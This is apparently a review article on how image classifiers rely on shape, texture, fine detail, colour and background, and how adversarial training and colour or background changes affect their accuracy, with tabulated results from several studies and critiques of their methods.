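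Grouping the classes also affects the result. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not among the 16 classes, and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's classes, networks gave the shape class for 4% of the images and the texture class for 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40%. Texture answers were more common either way, but the margin depended heavily on the scoring. Even a close repetition of the test can give a different result. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found a shape bias of 22.2% for ResNet-50, almost identical to the original figure, but 26.4% for AlexNet instead of 42.9%.

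### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify ordinary photographs well when their texture is removed. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the overall outline. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written class names.

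| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

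The second column is hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each square, so a network that needed only texture should have stayed accurate. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. They also find that the architecture does not fix this dependence, since the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern procedure that used stronger augmentation and regularisation.

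But the columns are not directly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed texture as thoroughly might have reduced the network's accuracy by much more than a fifth. Shuffling also creates artificial straight edges between the squares. And most of the test images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which could make the network look more robust than it is.

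Comparing people with networks in the same column avoids the first problem. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depends on fine surface detail far more than people do, although it depends even more on local shape.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues treat a crowd of bottles as texture, but Burgert and colleagues would count the bottles' contours as local shape. Both descriptions fit a network that gathers evidence from small regions.

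### Separated cues and rearranged parts

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict images, called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape (such as hourglass) and ten with a distinctive texture (such as brain coral). Each image shows one cue alone. The score for shape is

shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

where the rank is the position of the correct class in the network's ordering of all its classes. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. Texture sensitivity works the same way, and a network's preference for a cue is that cue's share of the two sensitivities added together.

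By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. People agreed much more about the new images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. However, the two cues come from different classes and never compete in this test. It therefore shows which cues a network can use on their own, but not which one it follows when both are present.

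Neither sort of picture tests whether a network notices how an object's parts fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

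ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. BagNets, which cannot combine evidence from distant parts of an image, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams between pieces do not reveal the answer. Among 86 networks, the correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score, so a network can evidently stop relying on texture without learning to recognise objects as wholes.

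### Networks trained with language

The image-processing parts of vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, come closest to people on these tests. In Burgert and colleagues' study, the CLIP network kept 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. On the anagrams, a vision transformer trained with SigLIP, a vision-language method, scored 77.8%. A transformer of the same size trained on class labels scored 23.6%, although the two had similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%).

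The result here also depends on the test. Kim and colleagues found no consistent preference for shape in three OpenCLIP networks when they used cue-conflict images, but a significant preference in all three when they separated the cues.

Language may not explain these results. One version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, scored 61.1% on the anagrams. Vision-language models also usually train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. Doshi and colleagues traced DINOv2's success to links between distant parts of the image. When they let each patch in a middle layer draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply. Cutting off only the near patches made little difference.

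### What survives of the texture claim

Standard ImageNet networks follow texture more often than shape when style transfer gives an image the shape of one object and the texture of another. Chen and colleagues reproduced that result, and neither rival test contradicts it. There is much weaker support for the broader claim that these networks mainly need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. It is more defensible to say that they rely on small-scale evidence, including texture and fragments of outline, and make little use of how the parts are arranged. Better training reduces this reliance, so it is not inherent in convolutional networks.

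Relying on texture sometimes helps. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version designed to favour shape. The second network spaces out the nine points that each small filter samples, so that they cover 7 × 7 positions instead of 3 × 3. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each network for several small datasets. The shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds, which coats help distinguish.

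On a collection of pure textures, though, the two networks scored almost the same, at 46.6% and 46.8%. The loss on dogs may therefore come from fine details of the face and body as well as from fur. The most useful cues also vary with the subject. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture did much more harm than with everyday photographs, perhaps because fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline.

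### Shape bias and resistance to small perturbations

Small perturbations can easily alter fine texture, so a network that ignored it might be harder to attack. Adversarially trained networks fit this expectation, at least on the original test. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training raised shape bias from 22.2% to 70.4% in ResNet-50, and to about 65% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also recognised 22.3% of silhouettes, compared with 4.0% for the standard one, and lost more accuracy when the researchers shuffled pieces of the image. Both networks had classified the original photographs correctly.

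Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with ResNet-18s on smaller datasets. In one test they pushed each pixel value towards black or white, which removes faint texture but keeps contours. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.6 might become 0.83. The adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than the standard ones, and maps of the pixels that most affected their predictions followed object outlines more closely.

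Another of their tests used stylised photographs. They included an underfitted network, with standard training but lower accuracy, to check that adversarially trained networks did not differ just because they were less accurate. These are some of the results for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Stylised images |
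|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.02% | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Standard, underfitted | 60.05% | 0.01% | 7.16% |
| Single-step attack, budget 8/255 | 66.21% | 0.01% | 15.07% |
| Single-step attack, budget 4/255 | 63.43% | 0.13% | 20.22% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 61.85% | 6.87% | 20.51% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 54.42% | 14.25% | 18.81% |

The last column counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the change of style. Adversarial training with PGD more than doubled this figure, which supports a link between robustness and relying less on texture. But training with the single-step attack at 8/255 also doubled it, and that network was no more resistant to PGD than the standard one. Relying less on texture therefore did not make the network robust. Zhang and Zhu do not draw this conclusion, and say only that robustness correlates with the ability to capture shapes and contours.

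Geirhos and colleagues found that adding Stylized-ImageNet images to the usual training set reduced errors on 13 of 15 common kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and snow. But resisting random noise is much easier than resisting an attack. Burgert and colleagues also cite work by Mummadi and colleagues suggesting that stylised images can improve resistance to corruption independently of shape bias, so the gain may not come from shape.

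The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 to almost every distortion except blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. A network can therefore identify a cat by its outline but still detect that outline from small differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can easily change.

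It is also unclear how far adversarially trained networks use shape as humans do. Doshi and colleagues found that larger training budgets raised shape bias but left the anagram score unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a baseline and found a large difference in shape preference with cue-conflict images, but no significant difference when the cues were separate (p = 0.49). They take this as evidence that their test is better, because adversarial training should not affect either cue. But they are assuming the answer to the question at issue, and a non-significant difference among 12 networks does not rule out a real one.

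Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made individual units in the networks respond more to simple patterns, such as colours and textures, and less to whole objects. A network can have a high shape bias without having units that detect shapes. The results are easiest to reconcile if adversarial training discourages the use of fine detail and leaves the network with coarse contours and broad areas of light and dark. In a cue-conflict image, these features would often match the object's shape without showing how its parts fit together.

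In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) inserted a fixed block from a language model between an image network and its classifier. They report that this often improved robustness to stronger adversarial perturbations. Their other method, which made the relations between images resemble those between written class descriptions, helped more with ordinary accuracy.

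### Spatial frequency

Texture and shape are hard to define, so some researchers sort image content by scale instead. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with its own direction, strength and position. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

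A row of pixels with the values 100, 108, 100, 108 is the sum of a constant level of 104 and a wave that alternates between −4 and +4 from one pixel to the next. A low-pass filter removes the wave and leaves 104 in every pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can reverse the wave by turning the row into 108, 100, 108, 100. Changes of that size could hardly affect a broad wave with a height of 50 levels.

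Frequency does not separate texture from shape, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies and a zebra's stripes may be broad enough to pass through a low-pass filter.

Early work with this method showed that networks use fine detail. Jo and Bengio tested networks on filtered images in 2017 and concluded that they tend to learn surface regularities of the training images instead of abstract concepts. In 2019, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The pictures looked plain grey to people, but the networks classified about half of them correctly. Wang and colleagues argued in 2020 that high-frequency content helps to explain why networks do so well on new photographs. Like the BagNet results, results from networks trained on filtered images do not show how much an ordinary network depends on such detail.

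Zhang and Zhu addressed that question by filtering only the test images, from an object collection called Caltech-256. Each figure is the share of originally correct answers that survived the filter:

| Training | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Standard, underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD, ℓ∞) | 71.1% | 3.6% |

Adversarial training almost removed the dependence on fine detail. Chen and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the first layer of AlexNet, where adversarial training produced smoother filters that block noise between neighbouring pixels. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to middle- and high-frequency disturbances but less resistant to low-frequency ones. Accuracy on images with simulated fog, which is mostly a low-frequency change, fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

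*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya et al., 2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with clear differences between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. The perturbations were not tied to high or low frequencies, which challenged the view, encouraged by the results above, that they are high-frequency noise. An attack follows the gradient of the loss, so it uses whatever frequencies the network is sensitive to. Blurring every image would therefore remove some perturbations but could not be a general defence.

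### Natural jammers

If networks use fragile detail because it usually predicts the label, it should sometimes mislead them on photographs that nobody has altered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They sorted the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set by which of the two networks was right:

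| Group | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The adversarially trained network is less accurate overall, but it correctly classifies 2,140 images that the standard network gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard network's errors on these images to "natural jammers", non-robust features that point to the wrong class. They label the images that only the standard network gets right "spurious", which assumes that it was right for a bad reason, although the detail it used may be part of the object, like the grain of fur.

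They then passed the images through low-pass filters of different strengths. One filter kept only waves that repeat at most 50 times across the 224-pixel image, which removes detail finer than about 4.5 pixels. With this filter, the standard network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed images and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the common images. A stronger filter, with a limit of 30 repetitions, reduced accuracy on the spurious images from 100% to 23.7%.

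The images were sorted so that the standard network scored 0% on the jammed ones and 100% on the spurious ones, so any alteration that changed its answers could only raise the first figure and lower the second. The size of the recovery is more informative, since a random new answer would be right about once in 1,000 tries. But the correct class may often have been a close second, in which case almost any mild disturbance could have corrected the answer. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also corrected some answers, as did painting over a 2% border.

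To test whether the fine detail alone causes the errors, Zhang and colleagues moved it to other photographs. They combined the low frequencies of a common image, x_c, with the high frequencies of a jammed one, x_j:

x_hybrid = F⁻¹( M · F(x_c) + (1 − M) · F(x_j) )

F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ turns the result back into an image, and M is a mask equal to 1 for waves that repeat at most 50 times and 0 for the rest. If the detail were misleading in itself, the classifier should give the hybrid the same wrong answer as the jammed image. This happened in only 0.17% of cases, averaged over five random pairings. When the researchers split a jammed image the same way and recombined its own two parts, the wrong answer returned in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure did not cause the low rate.

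A rate of 0.17% is close to chance for 1,000 classes. The misleading detail evidently works only with the broad structure of the photograph it came from. Zhang and colleagues call this spectral-spatial locking. It distinguishes natural jammers from a single perturbation that fools a network on many images.

The test was hard, however, because both networks had classified every host image correctly, so the hosts probably contained strong evidence for their own classes. It is also unclear whether only misleading detail is locked to its original image. Fine detail from a correctly classified cat might do just as badly at making the networks classify a photograph of a truck as a cat. The result rules out a "wrong-answer" pattern that transfers freely between images, but it does not show that jammed images work differently from others.

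Small changes to the photographs also changed which of them were jammed. After a crop that removed 2% at the edges, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images were no longer jammed, and 873 others became jammed. With crops of up to 8%, the number of jammed images stayed between 2,268 and 2,291, but the overlap with the original group kept shrinking. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that such transformations redistribute the vulnerability without reducing it. They report similar turnover after mild low-pass filtering and on six other datasets.

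Ordinary differences between networks could explain at least part of this. Any two networks make some different mistakes, even if both had standard training, and they tend to differ on images close to a boundary between classes. A slight crop would push some of those images across the boundary and bring others near it, leaving the total about the same. Comparing two standard networks in the same way would show how many of the 2,140 images remain to be explained by non-robust features.

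The proportion of jammed images was fairly stable across 17 adversarially trained networks, at 3.1% to 5.3%, but which images were jammed varied between networks. When two networks had different architectures, typically fewer than 15% of the images jammed for either were jammed for both. Deleting one network's jammed images from a dataset would therefore do little to help another network, because the misleading detail depends on what each network has learned as well as on what the photograph contains.

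## Colour: changes that are large in pixels and minor to people

Small perturbations barely change the colour of a large area. But an attacker with no limit on how much the pixels can change can turn a green frog purple, and people will still recognise it as a frog.

### Hue, saturation and value

Image files store amounts of red, green and blue, but hue, saturation and value describe colour more intuitively. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, measured as an angle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is how colourful a pixel is, from 0 for grey to 1 for the purest colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, and corresponds roughly to brightness.

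The RGB pixel (200, 50, 50) is a dull red. Turning its hue by 10 degrees gives (200, 75, 50), a slightly more orange red. This is a change of 25/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about three times the common budget of 8/255, which allows a turn of only about 3 degrees. A turn of 180 degrees gives (50, 200, 200) and changes all three numbers by 150.

Rotating the hue by a given angle changes each pixel in proportion to the gap between its largest and smallest RGB numbers, so vivid pixels change a lot and grey ones not at all. If every pixel's hue rotates by the same angle, the borders between regions stay in place and the object usually remains recognisable. But HSV value, which the rotation preserves, is only a rough measure of brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, yet yellow looks much brighter. A hue shift can therefore weaken or strengthen an outline as well as change its colour.

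### Random colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift attack needs no gradients. It searches over only two numbers, one for hue and one for saturation, whereas an attack that changes each pixel value separately searches over 3,072.

One random hue shift changed a standard CIFAR-10 network's answer on just over 14% of images. The attack lowered accuracy to 5.7% because it could try up to 1,000 shifts on each image. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 would succeed 99.3% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because similar hues tend to get similar answers, but a long search can still find a harmful colour when most colours are harmless.

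Adversarial training did not help. The accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images worked much better, giving 69.1% accuracy under attack and 89.9% on unaltered images, so much of this weakness came from the limited range of colours in the training set. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that such a network is probably still vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

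### Recolouring regions and transferring texture

Later attacks chose colours to suit the picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used a network that colours black-and-white photographs, guided by a few colour hints. They adjusted the hints until a classifier gave a wrong label they had chosen in advance. To keep the result plausible, they tried to preserve the colours of regions where colour is predictable, such as roads, and to change those of regions that could be almost any colour, such as umbrellas.

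On ImageNet photographs from ten classes, recolouring made each of three networks output the chosen label more than 99% of the time. Images recoloured for one network fooled another 18% to 31% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for three earlier attacks.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried the attack without the limits that kept colours realistic. The pictures often took on colours typical of the target class. One aimed at "golf cart" turned green all over, and a grey road turned blue when the target was a tench, a fish. These examples suggest classifiers learn the usual colours of an object's surroundings. The effect was weaker in the realistic version, which produced patches where the colour changed but the lightness did not. Such patches are rare in photographs, so the attack may have worked partly because they were unfamiliar to the network.

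The second attack adds texture from a picture of the target class. It works best when the network already represents that picture similarly to the original. It made ResNet-50 produce the target label 98% to 99% of the time. This agrees with other evidence that texture influences classifiers, but the method also directly raises the target class's probability, so we cannot attribute its success to texture alone.

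Recoloured images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 in 10% to 19% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for images with added texture. This difference would be expected if adversarial training makes models rely less on fine detail but not less on broad colour.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) limits how its attack can recolour each region of an image, based on what that region shows. The attack leaves the colours of people in the image unchanged, keeps sky, water and vegetation within natural-looking ranges, and lets other regions, such as walls and curtains, take any colour. It keeps lightness constant, which avoids most of the contrast changes that a hue shift can cause.

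ColorFool changed ResNet-50's prediction on 91.7% of ImageNet images while keeping regions such as sky and grass within natural colour ranges. Removing that restriction raised the rate only to 94.8%, so the attack gained little from unnatural colours. Images made to fool ResNet-50 also changed the prediction of AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, 59.2% of the time, but images made to fool AlexNet changed ResNet-50's prediction only 11.4% of the time.

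### Whether people notice

Researchers often call attacks like these "unrestricted". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit, in which human judges would decide the true class of each image. Fazlija and colleagues give a formal definition in the SCOOTER study. It starts with an image x that has one correct label, which the network f gives. An altered version x′, made by a method not defined by a norm limit on pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

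1. The label that people most often give to x′ is the same as for x.
2. The network gives x′ a different label.
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how real or modified an image looks and Δ is a small tolerance.

An image of a purple frog may meet the first condition, which concerns the label, but not the third, which concerns whether the change goes unnoticed. It is still an adversarial example in the usual, broader sense.

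To test the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues had each of their 346 participants rate 50 original and 50 altered images, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test. Failing to find a difference in ratings would not prove that the images looked equally real, so the researchers tested directly whether the average difference was within 0.2 points. All six attacks failed this test:

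| Attack | Success against the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts (Hosseini and Poovendran) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| Recolouring with hints (Bhattad and colleagues) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
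| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The first three attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues see no correlation between fooling the network and escaping notice. In their figures, though, the more successful attacks tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.71), but with six attacks this is only suggestive.

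Bhattad and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion. They showed people an original and an altered copy for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People picked the recoloured copy 47.6% of the time and the textured copy 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. These were the highest rates among several versions of each attack, and the lowest were 42.7% and 40.6%.

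The choice of network may explain part of the disagreement, because SCOOTER's attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required stronger changes. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that earlier papers may have displayed their best-looking samples. However, SCOOTER's participants had read about common ways of modifying images and were looking for signs of them, so a casual viewer might notice less.

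Participants rated how modified the images looked but did not name the objects, so the study did not test whether people would still give the images the same labels. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals. It is much safer to assume that people keep the label after a uniform hue shift.

Automated scores are a poor substitute for human ratings. Shamsabadi and colleagues judged ColorFool's images natural because a program that predicts perceived quality gave them about the same score as the originals, 5.24 against 5.23. Fazlija and colleagues did not test that program. They combined eight other measures, and Natural Color Fool scored best of the six attacks, even though people found it the most obvious.

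### When colour is evidence

For some subjects, a change of colour should change the classifier's answer. Doctors use colour to examine skin and stained tissue, for example, so recolouring a medical image may remove or falsify evidence. If a specialist would also change the diagnosis, the recoloured image is not an adversarial example.

Burgert and colleagues measured networks' reliance on a cue by weakening it, and found that medical-imaging networks depended on colour more than networks for everyday photographs did. They trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and tested them on greyscale copies. Accuracy fell substantially on most collections, though not on chest X-rays, which were already grey. It also fell noticeably for aerial and satellite images, perhaps because colour helps identify types of land cover.

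Colour matters less in everyday photographs, at least for broad categories such as "cat" and "car". People kept 99.9% of their accuracy on greyscale images. A ResNet-50 kept 92.4% with basic training and 94.8% with modern training, and the vision-language network CLIP kept 98.4%. The small network MobileNetV3 did worst, at 85.9%. When the researchers disrupted both shape and texture and left only colour, networks could classify almost nothing, which suggests that colour mainly supports other cues in these pictures.

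### Recent measurements

Colour seems to matter more when the classes are finer. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) tested a ResNet-34 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% in greyscale, about 84% of the original, and averaged 61.8% over ten hue rotations. Some of this loss may come from the images looking unfamiliar, since the network had trained on ordinary colours.

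They then compared several ways of training the same network. In two of them, the network learned partly by imitating a "teacher" network that never saw colour. One teacher had trained on edge drawings, the other on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness. The last column gives the loss of accuracy when the researchers added fine, high-frequency noise:

| Training of ResNet-34 | Unaltered images | Average over hue rotations | Points lost to hue rotation | Points lost to fine noise |
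|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 61.8% | 12.1 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.0% | 50.6% | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 72.2% | 62.3% | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Edge-drawing teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 5.0 | 35.5 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 4.3 | 12.2 |

Training that makes a network more resistant to fine noise can therefore make it less resistant to recolouring, and vice versa. Adversarial training almost eliminated the loss from noise but increased the loss from hue rotation, while the edge-drawing teacher had the reverse effect. This may be because a network discouraged from using fine detail relies more on broad colour. However, the adversarially trained network also trained for fewer rounds than the standard network and without some of its random image alterations, which could explain part of the extra sensitivity to colour.

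Newer vision-language models vary widely in how well they handle colour changes. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them on 493 pictures, each with nine recoloured versions, using questions whose answers did not depend on colour. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions. Scores ranged from 38.7% to 86.2%, and larger models generally did better. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% when prompted to reason step by step.

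This measure is strict and also penalises errors unrelated to colour. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 60%. Repeating the unaltered picture ten times would show how much of the inconsistency is due to colour.

*Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026) tested multimodal models on maps that use shading to show data. The models' average accuracy mostly varied by less than 2.5 percentage points across 12 hues, but they received the data along with the map, so they may not have needed the map's colours.

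Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, asked instead whether networks and people notice the same differences in colour. Around each of 18 reference hues, at several levels of saturation, they sampled 250 colours that people cannot tell from the reference and 250 that people can. From these 500, they took the 250 that each network represented as most similar to the reference and measured the overlap with the human set, as the number of colours in both sets divided by the number in either. The best of 50 networks averaged about 0.22, which Ehab and colleagues interpret as weak agreement. But under the procedure they describe, choosing 250 colours at random would give about 0.33. Weak agreement alone does not easily explain a score below chance, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

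Models can also give too little weight to the colours in an image. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored only around 30% when asked to name the colours of objects in abnormally coloured pictures. The paper suggests that they may attach a colour to the wrong object, or that what they have learned about objects' usual colours may interfere. For example, a model might call a blue banana yellow.

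## Background: a non-semantic cue that small perturbations barely touch

Replacing a photograph's background, like recolouring the photograph, changes the pixels a lot but not the label. A classifier that relies on the broad appearance of a background, such as the grass behind a cow, can resist small perturbations and still fail when the scene changes.

### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

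Xiao and colleagues built their test set, ImageNet-9, from ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle, insect and fish. ImageNet supplies a box around each object, and an algorithm called GrabCut traces the object's outline. With these, the researchers made several versions of each photograph:

- Background only: repeated strips of the background cover the object's box.
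- Object only: everything except the object is black.
- Same-class background: the object appears in a scene from another photograph of its own class.
- Random background: the scene comes from a randomly chosen class.
- Next-class background: the scene comes from the next class in a fixed list, so it always suggests the same wrong answer.

Networks trained on images without the object classified 42% to 49% of the intact photographs correctly, compared with 11% by chance. The background-only images still reveal a little about the object, because the size of the covered box is visible. A network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of these background-only images correctly.

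Xiao and colleagues measured how much a mismatched background lowers accuracy by subtracting accuracy on random backgrounds from accuracy on same-class backgrounds. Both sets of images are cut and pasted, so the difference, called the background gap, excludes most of the damage from pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Its background gap was 6.0 points, less than half the 13.9 points it lost between the originals and the same-class composites.

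The gap was 6 to 14 points for five ImageNet networks and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. More accurate ImageNet networks tended to do better on backgrounds alone and to have smaller gaps. They had learned more from backgrounds but were misled by them less often. All these figures are from 2020.

### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would make the classifier mislabel each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made it name the background's class instead. The most effective insect background did this for 52% of non-insect objects.

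The 87.5% is a worst-case figure, like the result of the 1,000 colour shifts. If a search tried backgrounds from all 3,600 test photographs of the other eight classes, and each background independently had a 0.06% chance of misleading the network, the search would succeed on about 88% of objects. With a single random background, a comparable network was right about three quarters of the time.

### Training on random backgrounds

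If backgrounds mislead a network because they predict the label in training, breaking that link should help. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on the original ImageNet-9 photographs and another on the random-background version:

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Same-class background | 73.8% | 71.3% |
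| Random background | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Next-class background | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 13 points. Most of that drop probably comes from training on pasted images. A third network, trained on same-class composites, could still use the background but scored only 75.0% on the originals. Making the backgrounds uninformative therefore seems to account for about two of the 13 points.

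Other changes to training reduced the gap much less. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced it by 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

### Newer classifiers

Recent classifiers still depend on backgrounds, although the newer tests use different images and do not show directly whether the 2020 gaps have shrunk. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted other objects into the scenes. They sorted these combinations by how different the pasted object's class was from that of the original object. Using the final-layer weight vectors of a classifier, the distance between classes i and j is

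d(i, j) = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

They rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers. Hens, for example, are close to other birds. Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 networks they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the best and worst matches. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position, but it depended on how they defined distance, since measures based on word meanings gave different curves. In some scenes, mostly ones with human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

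Six representative networks predicted the object's exact class 13.3% of the time when it was erased and nothing was put in its place, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

Bersch and colleagues also examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine the evidence from them. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. In one transformer, the correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A rule for choosing between the top two classes raised that network's overall accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers tuned the rule on the same images they used to test it. Some errors may therefore come from how the network weighs the object against the scene, rather than from failing to detect the object.

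Misleading backgrounds can also transfer between classifiers. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest way to assign one background to each object, then tested that assignment on a second group of classifiers with new photographs. Average accuracy for 14 classifiers in the second group was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Accuracy generally fell more for those with lower ImageNet accuracy.

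This drop is far smaller than one might expect from the 87.5% figure, because Li fixed one background type per object type instead of searching for a new background for every image. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for much of the drop. Without those objects and backgrounds, it was about three points.

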